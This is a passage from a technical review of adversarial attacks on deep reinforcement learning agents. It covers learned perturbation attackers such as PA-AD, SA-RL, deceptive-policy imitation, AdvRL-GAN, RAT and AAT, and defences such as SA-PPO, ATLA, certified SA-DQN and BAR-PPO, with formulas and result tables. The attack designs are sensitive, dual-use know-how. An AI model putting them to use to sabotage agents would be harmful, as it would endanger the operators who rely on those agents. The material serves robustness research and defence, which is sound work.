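In pixel space, brightening part of the screen may make the victim brake, and brightening it further may make it accelerate, so an attacker who searches over images has to find both the direction and the size of the change. In the space of action probabilities, the attacker only has to find the direction by trial and error, and the actor can work out the distance without using reward.

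### What "optimal" assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director paired with an exact actor produces the strongest attack within the budget. Training a neural network does not guarantee an optimal director, and an exact actor would have to search every allowed image. In practice, the actor takes one FGSM step. For victims that choose actions at random from their probabilities, it also replaces the strict condition on direction with a sum:

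$$\left\|\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\right\| + \lambda \cos\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, d\right)$$

The first term measures the size of the change and the second measures how well it matches the director's direction, so the actor may choose a large change whose direction differs slightly from the director's. The weight λ made little difference, and the victim's average score in Pong stayed between −18 and −20 as λ varied from 0.2 to 5. The FGSM step always uses the full budget, so against these victims the director can no longer choose to leave the image unchanged.

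Sun and colleagues argue that such approximations matter less than the size of the learning problem, which can keep SA-RL's training far from the optimum.

PA-AD's smaller search requires white-box access, because the actor uses the victim's gradients at every step, both in training and during the attack. An attacker without the victim's weights could compute perturbations on a substitute agent, but would lose the guarantee. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders, who can inspect their own agents, more than attackers. The director also requires a lot of training. It trained for 5 million frames against each DQN victim, which had itself trained for 6 million.

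### Results in games and on robots

The Atari tests covered seven victims trained with DQN and six trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The table shows six of the 13, with scores averaged over 1,000 episodes. The one-step column gives the score under the strongest of three attacks: FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and the maximal action difference attack. The critic attack does not apply to A2C because A2C does not learn a Q function.

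| Game and victim | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best one-step attack | Critic attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
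| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −11 | – | 20 | −13 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 940 | – | 1,661 | 507 |

PA-AD left victims with the lowest average score in all 13 cases, although its small lead over the best one-step attack in DQN Seaquest could be due to chance. In some later comparisons, PA-AD ranks below a one-step attack. In Pong, it made the DQN victim lose every point with changes of about a twentieth of one brightness level. SA-RL did no better than random noise, despite training for as many steps as PA-AD.

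PA-AD has fewer outputs to learn than SA-RL and can also use gradients, so comparing the two attacks does not separate the effects of these advantages. At the start of training, PA-AD already behaves much like the maximal action difference attack, whereas SA-RL starts as random noise. PA-AD also learned faster in CartPole, where the observation has only four numbers, so the number of outputs can hardly be what slowed SA-RL. The gradients therefore account for part of the improvement, but the experiments do not show how much.

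The gap was smaller on the robots, where SA-RL does work. Sun and colleagues attacked PPO victims with the same budgets as Zhang and colleagues.

| Robot | Numbers in the observation | Budget | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | −872 | −2580 |

PA-AD gained most on Ant, which has by far the largest observation, and was weaker than SA-RL on HalfCheetah. PA-AD's figures come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers. A search over 216 training settings on Walker2d better indicates what an attacker should expect from a single run. With SA-RL, most settings left the victim with a reward between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its normal 4,472, and only one reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000. With PA-AD, about a tenth of the settings reached that range, and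 another tenth reduced the reward to between 500 and 1,000. PA-AD was much more reliable, but most of its runs were still far weaker than the published result.

### Imitating the worst player

Qiaoben and colleagues separate planning from perturbation completely. In the first stage, they train an ordinary agent to play the same game as badly as possible, by rewarding it for losing reward. This agent, which they call the deceptive policy, chooses its own actions and never meets the victim. In the second stage, the attacker perturbs each observation so that the victim imitates it:

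$$\min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}) \,\|\, \pi^{-}(\cdot \mid s)\right)$$

π⁻ is the deceptive policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move further apart. The attacker minimises it with either one FGSM step or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

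Only the first stage deals with future reward. It assumes that the victim will keep following the worst policy, which Qiaoben and colleagues call the optimistic assumption. The deceptive policy needs little training because it chooses among joystick actions instead of images. In the Atari games it trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims. The attacker can also reuse one deceptive policy against different victims and with different budgets.

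Against DQN victims, the two-stage attack with ten PGD steps reduced the score from 9,402 to 14 in Qbert, from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 2,252 to 7 in BeamRider. The critic attack, also with ten PGD steps, reduced the scores in the same games to 158, 96 and 150. The methods performed similarly in Pong because even one-step attacks brought the victims' scores close to −21 at the chosen budgets. Each Atari score is an average of only five episodes, and Qiaoben and colleagues left learned attackers out of the comparison because they considered such attackers too inefficient for images.

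On the robots, Qiaoben and colleagues compared their two-stage attack with SA-RL. The two-stage attack left the agent with less reward on Hopper (112 against 637 for SA-RL), Walker2d (−30 against 880) and Ant (−841 against −493), but SA-RL left less on HalfCheetah (−658 against −315). The budgets for Ant and HalfCheetah match those of Sun and colleagues, whose attack, PA-AD, reduced reward to −2580 on Ant and −356 on HalfCheetah. PA-AD's large lead on Ant is partly due to selection, because its figure comes from the best of 50 attackers, while Qiaoben and colleagues used the median of five deceptive policies.

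### Searching in a compressed space

*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) uses a different method to reduce the number of decisions the attacker must make. Its attack, AdvRL-GAN, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker's network encodes the current frame as latent features, a compressed description of the image, and adds a learned vector to them. The generator turns the result into the image that the victim sees.

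The attacker learns through the REINFORCE algorithm, without a critic, using the victim's reward with its sign reversed. After each episode, REINFORCE uses the total reward to make that episode's perturbations more or less likely. This accounts for delayed harm, but imprecisely, because every perturbation in the episode gets the same credit. Training also penalizes images that fail to induce the victim's least likely action, latent features that stray from a standard normal distribution, and large pixel changes.

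Yu and Sun compared the attack with perturbations that other methods had computed on a substitute agent. The victims were trained with A3C.

| Game | No attack | Best attack through a substitute | AdvRL-GAN | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.8 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 3.5 |
| Pong | 20.6 | 19.5 | −12.1 | −22.0 |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,890 | 1,767 | 250 |

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21, so the −22 must be an error. AdvRL-GAN's advantage is clear only in Pong, where the perturbations from a substitute hardly worked. It also changed each pixel less on average, by about 0.00016 in Pong, and made most of its changes around the paddle that had to catch the ball. However, the attack penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit, so single pixels may change by much more than the average. This makes the results hard to compare with those of attacks under a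 maximum-norm budget.

It is also unclear how much of the attack's effect comes from planning. When Yu and Sun removed the penalty for failing to induce the least likely action, the victim's score in Pong rose by 32.6 points, back to its normal level. In Pong, then, the reward signal alone was not enough, and the attack depended on an essentially one-step objective. Yu and Sun removed each penalty in turn but never the reward signal, so their results don't show how much damage the one-step objective does without it. The printed formula for the least-likely-action penalty also has the attacker's output where the victim's action probabilities should be, so it is hard to tell how the penalty works without the victim's gradients.

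Yu and Sun call the setting black-box because the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but the attacker does need to know which action the victim is least likely to choose. An outsider who sees only the chosen actions could not tell. Yu and Sun also describe their attack as the first to use reinforcement learning against a deep reinforcement learning agent, but Tretschk and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere, and Zhang and colleagues all did this earlier.

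### Letting a person choose the behaviour

An attacker may want the victim to behave in a specific way, which minimising the victim's reward may not achieve. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. Minimising the robot's reward keeps it away from the coins, but a saboteur may want it to walk into a bomb, which may not affect its reward at all.

RAT replaces the deceptive policy with an intention policy, which learns the desired behaviour from human judgements. A person watches pairs of short clips and says which is closer to the goal. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₀ and R₁, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

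$$\frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73 per cent. The intention policy learns to maximise this reward, and a critic trained alongside it estimates the sum of future rewards.

A second network produces the perturbations. It is trained to make the victim's action probabilities match those of the intention policy, and a third network sets each state's weight in this training. A state gets more weight when matching the intention policy more closely there also leads to actions that the critic scores highly, so the training focuses on the states that matter most for the attacker's goal.

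Bai and colleagues report that RAT induced chosen behaviours in simulated robots more effectively than earlier attacks. It also worked on Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded behaviour and predict actions as the next items in a sequence. Bai and colleagues prove that training converges under certain conditions, but it may stop improving before the victim adopts the chosen behaviour. RAT also does little to address the difficulty of attacking large images, since its perturbation network still outputs one number for each number in the observation.

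### When the target is out of reach

The methods differ in whether their estimates of future reward allow for perturbations that fail.

| Method | Where the estimate of future reward comes from | What produces the perturbation | Does the estimate allow for failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | Director trained on the victim under attack | Gradient search | Yes |
| Two-stage attack | Deceptive policy playing alone | Gradient search | No |
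| AdvRL-GAN | Total reward of attacked episodes | Latent vector and generator | Yes |
| RAT | Critic of the intention policy | Trained network | No |

The deceptive policy has the same weakness as the DQN in Tretschk and colleagues' two-part attacker, since it is trained as if the victim always takes the chosen action. If each step of a ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole plan succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. A failure can also leave the victim in a state that the deceptive policy rarely visited during training, where its choices are less reliable. RAT's state weights do not solve this problem, because its critic is trained as if the intention policy fully controls the victim from the next step on.

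A counterexample by Sun and colleagues shows that imitation can go wrong even in a single decision. In a version with invented numbers, three actions earn 10, 5 and 0, and the victim chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an expected reward of 6. The deceptive policy almost always takes the third action and gives the other two the same tiny probability. The attacker's budget is enough to shift 0.2 of probability from either of the first two actions to the third.

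| Probability taken from | New probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 4 |
| Second action | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5 |

The first option does more damage, but an attacker who follows the imitation objective chooses the second, because its more evenly spread probabilities give a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence. PA-AD's director receives the reward that follows each push, so it can learn to request the first option.

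The results of Qiaoben and colleagues show how much their two-stage attack depends on the perturbation step. Against the DQN victim in BeamRider, the attack with one FGSM step left a score of 308, making it weaker than the critic attack, which left 134. A more thorough search, with ten PGD steps and the same deceptive policy, lowered the score to 7. Against the A2C victim in Qbert, however, the more thorough search weakened the attack, raising the score from 47 to 301.

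The two-stage attack's theoretical guarantee also requires the victim to imitate the deceptive policy very closely. In an example with γ = 0.99, a rival attack leaves the victim 100 points above the worst possible return, and imitation errors raise the victim's expected return by at most 1 point in any state. The two-stage attack is then guaranteed to be stronger only if the victim's probability for every action differs from the deceptive policy's by less than 1 per cent.

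An attacker can fix the mismatch by training the deceptive policy through the victim. The policy chooses a target action, the perturbation step tries to induce it, and the policy learns from what the victim actually does. This turns the deceptive policy into PA-AD's director. The attacker then has to retrain it for each victim and each budget, because both affect which actions the attacker can induce. The director also learns the limits of the search used in training, so one trained with single FGSM steps may avoid target actions that a stronger search could induce. If the budget is large enough to induce every action in every state, the mismatch disappears, and a perfect deceptive policy guides the attack as well as a perfect director.

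## Training agents against learned attackers, 2020 to 2026

Developers can attack their own agent to measure how badly it can fail, or to train it to cope with attacks. A weak attack gives a misleading measurement and is nearly useless for training, so from 2020 onwards researchers tested and trained agents with stronger attackers. Some later found that the strongest attacker isn't always the best one to train against.

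### What an attack proves

If one attack within the budget reduces an agent's return to 1,000, the strongest attack reduces it to 1,000 or less. Every attack therefore gives an upper limit on the attacked value. A lower limit requires a proof that covers all allowed perturbations, including those that nobody has tried:

$$\text{certified return} \;\le\; V_{\text{att}} \;\le\; \text{return under any known attack}$$

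(Measured returns are averages over a limited number of episodes, so the upper limit is subject to chance.)

A failed attack shows only that this particular attacker found nothing harmful. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues attacked a Walker2d agent trained with a defence against perturbations. The agent earned a reward of 4875 without an attack, 3356 under SA-RL and 997 under PA-AD. Both attackers had the same budget and had learned against the finished agent. Someone who tried only SA-RL would have overestimated the agent's worst-case reward by a factor of more than three.

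### Why early adversarial training failed

The simplest defence is adversarial training, attacking the agent while it learns. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents under the critic attack, applied on either half or all of the training steps, and compared them with agents trained by their own method, SA-PPO. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack, then the reward under the strongest of five attacks.

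| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3168 / 734 | 4620 / 914 | 5271 / 884 |
| Critic attack on half the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Critic attack on all steps | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA-PPO, convex version | 3704 / 1224 | 4487 / 2076 | 6401 / 4690 |
| SA-PPO, noisy search | 3523 / 1403 | 4912 / 2468 | 6624 / 6074 |

The agents trained under the critic attack never learned to walk. Attacking them on Walker2d barely lowered their reward, but only because it was already so low.

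This collapse did not recur when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021. Agents trained under the critic attack earned 2755 on Hopper and 4058 on Walker2d when not attacked. But the strongest attack reduced their rewards to 291 and 733, below the 636 and 1086 that ordinary agents earned under it. The critic attack was probably too weak for training against it to help much, since against PPO agents it minimises V instead of Q.

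Adversarial training also failed on Atari games. A DQN agent trained with half its frames under attack still lost every point in Pong when attacked. Without an attack, it scored 10, compared with 21 for an ordinary agent.

### Keeping the action steady

SA-PPO uses no attacker during play. It follows from the upper limit on the gap between clean and attacked value, which shrinks if perturbations cannot shift the victim's action probabilities very much. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty, called a regulariser, to PPO's usual loss:

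$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)$$

The penalty, weighted by κ, uses the same distance between actions as the maximal action difference attack, where μ(s) is the victim's mean action. For each state in the training data, training searches for the allowed observation that would change the action most, then updates the policy to reduce that change. A noisy gradient search may miss the worst observation. The convex version instead calculates an upper bound on the change across all allowed observations and reduces that bound.

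SA-PPO made the agents for all three robots much more robust, and the Humanoid agents also earned more reward without an attack. The tests included Robust Sarsa, which used critics trained for each finished agent, but no attacker that had learned from reward. Zhang and colleagues added such an attacker a year later. It reduced an SA-PPO agent's reward to 2908 on Walker2d and 2511 on Ant, compared with 3808 and 3412 under Robust Sarsa.

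The regulariser contains no estimate of reward, so it suppresses harmless changes of action along with harmful ones. This can lower the agent's reward when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO earned 3632, about half of ordinary PPO's 7117. On Hopper, raising κ to 1 reduced the reward to 1436. In the extreme case, the agent's actions would not depend on its observations.

### A guaranteed return

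The convex calculation can also prove that an attack will fail. Zhang and colleagues used it this way with SA-DQN, a version of their method for Atari games, where the penalty pushes the preferred action's Q-value above all others for every allowed image. Suppose the preferred action's Q-value is at least 0.5 higher than any other action's on the true image, and the calculation shows that no perturbation within the budget can reduce any of these gaps by more than 0.3. The action is then certified, meaning that no attacker with that budget can change it.

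A certificate for one frame shows that the attacker cannot change the agent's action on that frame. If every frame in an episode is certified, the attacker cannot change the return either, because each action leads the game to the same next state as it would have reached without an attack.

The table gives the results for a budget of 1/255, one level of brightness, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Game | No attack | Under a 50-step gradient attack | Certified actions |
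|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The score of 21 in Pong is therefore certain for the episodes tested, while an ordinary DQN agent scored −21 under a weaker, 10-step attack. The Freeway score is also certain, unless rounding hides a few uncertified frames. In BankHeist, about one action in 60 has no certificate. At the first such frame, the attacker might lead the game to a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the later certificates would no longer apply. A proof would have to cover every action the victim might take there, and the number of possible paths grows with each uncertified frame. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified reward impossible for most tasks.

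They also trained an SA-DQN agent with a gradient search instead of the convex calculation. This agent also kept its score of 21 in Pong under a 10-step attack, but none of its actions had a certificate. It may be just as safe, since the calculation overestimates what an attacker can do, but the attack result alone cannot prove it.

### When no policy is best everywhere

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist under attack, using the three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing when attacked. The states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or state 3. The attacker may show it any of the three states, and γ is 0.99.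 The table gives the return under the strongest attack.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A deterministic policy that stays after some observations and moves after others earns nothing, because the attacker can always show the observation that leads to the wrong action. The other two deterministic policies, always staying and always moving, each do worse than tossing a coin from at least one starting state, so no deterministic policy matches random choice from every starting state.

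No policy is best from every state either. Such a policy would have to match the return of 100 from states 2 and 3, so it must always stay when it sees either of them. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes move when it sees state 1. But the attacker can then show it state 1 while it is in state 2, which lowers its return from there below 100. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

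The theorems apply only to memoryless policies. An agent that knows it started in state 1 and remembers its own actions can move once and then stay there, which earns 100 regardless of what the attacker shows it.

### Alternating training

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues gave the victim both a memory and a stronger opponent. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the victim together with an SA-RL attacker:

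1. The attacker's network stays fixed while the victim plays a batch of steps on falsified observations. PPO then updates the victim to earn more reward.
2. The victim's network stays fixed while the attacker perturbs another batch. PPO then updates the attacker to leave the victim with less reward.
3. The two updates alternate for 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant. The developer then keeps the victim and discards the attacker.

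When the attacker is fixed, the victim faces a partially observable problem. Each true state produces false observations with fixed probabilities, and several true states can produce the same observation. Earlier observations and actions help the victim tell these states apart. In the grid world where the attacker had repeatedly driven the victim into a trap, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight internal memory states that earned an almost perfect reward against the same attacker. This was an easier test than a fresh attack because the attacker could not adapt to the new policy.

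Exact solutions of this kind are out of reach for simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues instead used a recurrent network, the LSTM, which carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next. (Memory also gives an attacker a new target.)

To test each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with it and selected the one with median robustness. They then trained new attackers against that finished agent, giving the attackers recurrent networks if the agent had one. Each cell shows the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of six kinds of attack.

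| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
| Ordinary PPO, recurrent | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5696 / −513 | 5609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
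| ATLA, recurrent, with regulariser | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

Memory made little difference to agents trained without an attacker, but it improved ATLA on all four robots. Without memory, ATLA was less robust than SA-PPO on all four, although Zhang and colleagues claim that it was better on Hopper and Walker2d. Adding the regulariser made the largest difference on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. A network with so many inputs can overreact to tiny changes even when its policy is otherwise sound, and training against an attacker did not fix this.

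Alternating training doesn't improve an agent steadily. Four fifths of the way through training, the Hopper agent with memory and the regulariser earned 3181 under the Robust Sarsa attack, but by the end it earned 2244. This may be because the agent adapts to its current opponent and loses some of its defence against others.

Sun and colleagues later used PA-AD as the opponent in alternating training, and reported better robustness than earlier methods on several tasks.

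### Robustness against ordinary performance

Most deployed agents will rarely meet an attacker, so a defence that halves their ordinary performance may not be worth using. Li and colleagues argue that the conflict between ordinary performance and robustness comes mainly from the training process. They consider only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. In the three-state environment, the attacker could then make the agent confuse states 2 and 3, since the agent should stay in both, but not states 1 and 2. Under this restriction, one policy is best both with and without an attack. The restriction rules out attacks that hide information the agent needs, so the conflict can be real when such attacks are possible.

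They then compared ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which trains the agent for the highest return under the strongest attack. The table also includes SA-PPO and their own method, BAR-PPO. Each cell again gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
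| ARPO | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| BAR-PPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

The tests included SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained against each victim. ARPO agents resisted these attacks far better than ordinary agents but gave up between 32 and 72 per cent of their ordinary reward. Li and colleagues also measure robustness as the share of reward lost under attack, which can make a poor agent look robust. On Ant, the ARPO agent lost less than 4 per cent of its reward and the BAR-PPO agent lost 44 per cent, but the BAR-PPO agent still earned far more under attack.

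Li and colleagues attribute ARPO's low rewards to gradient training, which improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small change helps. The policies between a mediocre robust policy and a good one may be fragile, with very low return under the strongest attack. Training then gets stuck at the mediocre policy, because it would have to pass through the fragile ones to reach the good one. In an environment with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution.

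BAR-PPO replaces the strongest attacker with a one-step attacker that changes the victim's action probabilities as much as possible. It also adds some ordinary training, but changing the attacker alone raised the reward by 75 to 156 per cent over ARPO when there was no attack, and the worst-case reward by 4 to 209 per cent.

The theory behind this substitution is incomplete. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who follows the gradient of the victim's return does more damage the more it changes the action probabilities. But the largest change is not necessarily the most harmful. The maximal action difference attack, for example, had already proved weak on Walker2d.

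How much reward an agent loses in attack-free conditions after robust training also depends on the method. On HalfCheetah without an attack, a memoryless agent trained with ATLA earned a reward of 5417, while an agent trained with ARPO earned 1412. Li and colleagues' main comparison leaves out ATLA, so it does not show whether BAR-PPO is better than recurrent alternating training.

### Limiting the opponent

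A fixed perturbation budget can be too large in one state and too small in another. If a robot has to cross a narrow bridge, a large perturbation may make crossing impossible for any policy, so the robot learns nothing from trying. On open ground, the same perturbation may be harmless. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size of each perturbation so that the agent can still earn a reasonable return.

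An attack is α-reward-preserving if it satisfies

$$Q^*_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Each Q* is the return of the best possible agent for its situation, which is either this attack, the worst allowed attack, or no attack. If the best agent could earn 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one, α = 0.6 requires that 6.8 remain achievable. Q* differs from the attacked value, which is computed for a fixed victim that cannot adapt.

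The choice of α also affects which risks the agent learns to avoid. Roughly, a safer route becomes preferable if its advantage under the worst attack is more than α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage without an attack. At α = 0.6, a route that scores 10 points lower without an attack must score more than 15 points higher under the worst attack.

The best possible agent is unknown in practice, so Schott and colleagues use a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it in training. Two critics estimate the copy's future return:

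- One critic covers perturbations of constant size. It estimates the return with no perturbation and with full-sized perturbations, which together set the required minimum.
- The other critic estimates the return if the next perturbation has size η and later ones follow the α rule. The attacker tries 40 sizes and finds the largest for which this estimate stays above the minimum.

The attacker then draws the actual size at random, with a 99 per cent chance that it falls below this limit and an average of about a fifth of the limit. The estimate of reward under continued attack affects only the size of the perturbation. The direction comes from a gradient through a critic that estimates reward under ordinary play, as in the corrected critic attack.

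Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They took an agent that had already trained for 20 million steps without an attack and trained it for another 30 million steps under attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results over a wide range of perturbation sizes, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size did well mainly at that size. Training with random sizes produced broader robustness, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward than these agents both with and without an attack. In tests with other attacks, an agent trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size.

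These results are averages over three training runs on one robot. The test attacks used critic gradients, random directions or pushes towards a randomly chosen nearby action. None of them trained an attacker against the finished agent, so SA-RL or PA-AD might find weaknesses that these tests missed.

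## Attacks that take earlier perturbations into account, 2023 to 2026

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation from the current state, guided by an estimate of later reward. In February 2026, He and colleagues argued that because such attackers ignore the perturbations they have already applied, successive perturbations are largely unrelated and reduce the victim's reward less than a coordinated sequence would. To correct this, they built an attacker with a memory. Other recent work attacks victims that have memory, limits how fast a perturbation may change, or measures the harm that remains after an attack stops.

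### When the past adds nothing

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process if the victim is fixed and memoryless, the attacker sees the full true state, and the budget applies to each step separately. An attack rule that uses only the current true state can therefore do as much damage as any rule that also uses earlier steps.

An earlier perturbation can affect the future only through the action it caused, and the consequences of that action are already part of the current state. For example, a car might reach the same bend at the same speed in two episodes, just after the attacker made it swerve in one and left it alone in the other. If the attacker now shows the car the same false observations in both episodes, the car responds in the same way and the same rewards follow. The best perturbation is therefore the same in both, so the attacker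 gains nothing by remembering the swerve.

An attack that doesn't use earlier perturbations can still produce correlated ones, because consecutive states are usually similar and tend to lead to similar perturbations. When the best perturbation changes abruptly between steps, an attacker who kept the perturbation steady would do less damage.

He and colleagues present the missing memory as a fault of reward-based attacks in general, with or without access to the victim's weights. Under the assumptions above, it cannot lower the greatest possible damage. Memory can help in other circumstances:

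- The victim has a memory, or its input combines several frames, so an earlier perturbation may still influence what it does.
- The budget links steps to each other, for example by limiting how much a perturbation may change from one step to the next.
- The attacker sees only part of the state. A single video frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.
- Memory makes training easier. An equally good memoryless attacker exists, but training may not find it.

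In the first three cases, the attacker needs only the missing quantity, such as the contents of the victim's memory, the previous perturbation or the speed of the ball. If the attacker can read that quantity directly, it again needs no memory of its own.

### A victim that remembers

A simple model of a victim's memory is a running average of its observations:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,o_t$$

The victim acts on its memory h, not on the latest observation o. If the attacker adds the same perturbation d to every observation, h shifts by 0.1d after one step and by about half of d after seven, and the shift approaches d in the limit. If the attacker alternates between d and −d, each perturbation undoes most of the previous one's effect. The size of the shift then settles at x = 0.1d − 0.9x, or about 0.053d. With the same budget at every step, the constant perturbation eventually shifts h 19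 times as far.

An attacker needs no memory to keep a perturbation constant, since it can add d every time. It needs to know the past when the best direction depends on what h already contains. Suppose h is a car's estimate of its distance from the middle of the lane, and the car hits a barrier if h reaches 0.45 or −0.45. An earlier bend has left h at either 0.4 or −0.4. The true observation now stays at 0, and the attacker can add or subtract up to 0.5. Adding 0.5 at every step causes a crash in seven steps if h starts at 0.4, but takes 28 steps if h starts at −0.4, because the perturbation must first cancel the old value.

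With only ten steps, the attacker has to push in the direction h already leans. An attacker who sees only the current observation has to guess that direction, and fails half the time if both directions are equally likely. An attacker who remembers the bend, or can read h, always succeeds.

Reward-based attackers with memory existed earlier than the criticism by He and colleagues implies. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used recurrent networks for their learned attackers whenever the victim's network was recurrent.

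Atari agents have a different kind of short memory, because their input is a stack of the last four frames. If an attacker alters each frame once as it arrives and the altered frame stays in the stack, each perturbation influences four decisions, so the attacker has to take the previous three perturbations into account. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the attacker instead adds a new perturbation to the whole four-frame input at every step, starting each time from the clean input. No earlier perturbation is left in the stack, so these victims count as memoryless in the theory.

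### The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer

The attack, called the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The transformer predicts the next perturbation from the sequence of states, victim actions, perturbations and advantages so far.

AAT learns from recorded episodes. With white-box access, He and colleagues collected 40,000 episodes in which other methods attacked the victim. Five methods each supplied a fifth of the data: FGSM, Kos and Song's value-based timing, the strategically-timed attack, random noise, and EDGE, which looks for the critical steps of an episode. In the black-box setting, the recordings came from substitute agents.

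The network uses attention to compare the current step with each earlier step, gives the earlier steps weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of their contents. AAT does this separately for the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, rather than once for the whole history as ordinary attention would, so that the long history does not outweigh the most recent steps. A gate, computed from the current state and each window's result, then sets how much each window contributes.

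Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$L = \left(\pi(s_t + \delta_t) - a_t\right)^2 + \|\delta_t\|_2$$

where δ_t is the perturbation and a_t is the action that the attacker wants. The first term pushes the victim towards that action and the second keeps the perturbation small. Neither contains any reward. Future reward enters only through the advantage, which the network receives as an input and learns to associate with more or less harmful perturbations. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and AAT generates a perturbation to match. A perturbation for Breakout takes 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 8.4 for FGSM, because AAT does not compute gradients once training is over.

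### Checking the advantage

To estimate the advantage, He and colleagues train two critics on the recordings, Q(s, a, δ) and V(s, a). The target for Q is

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

They train V with an asymmetric squared error, which penalises V more for being below Q than above it. This moves V towards the highest value of Q in the recorded data. The advantage is A = Q − V.

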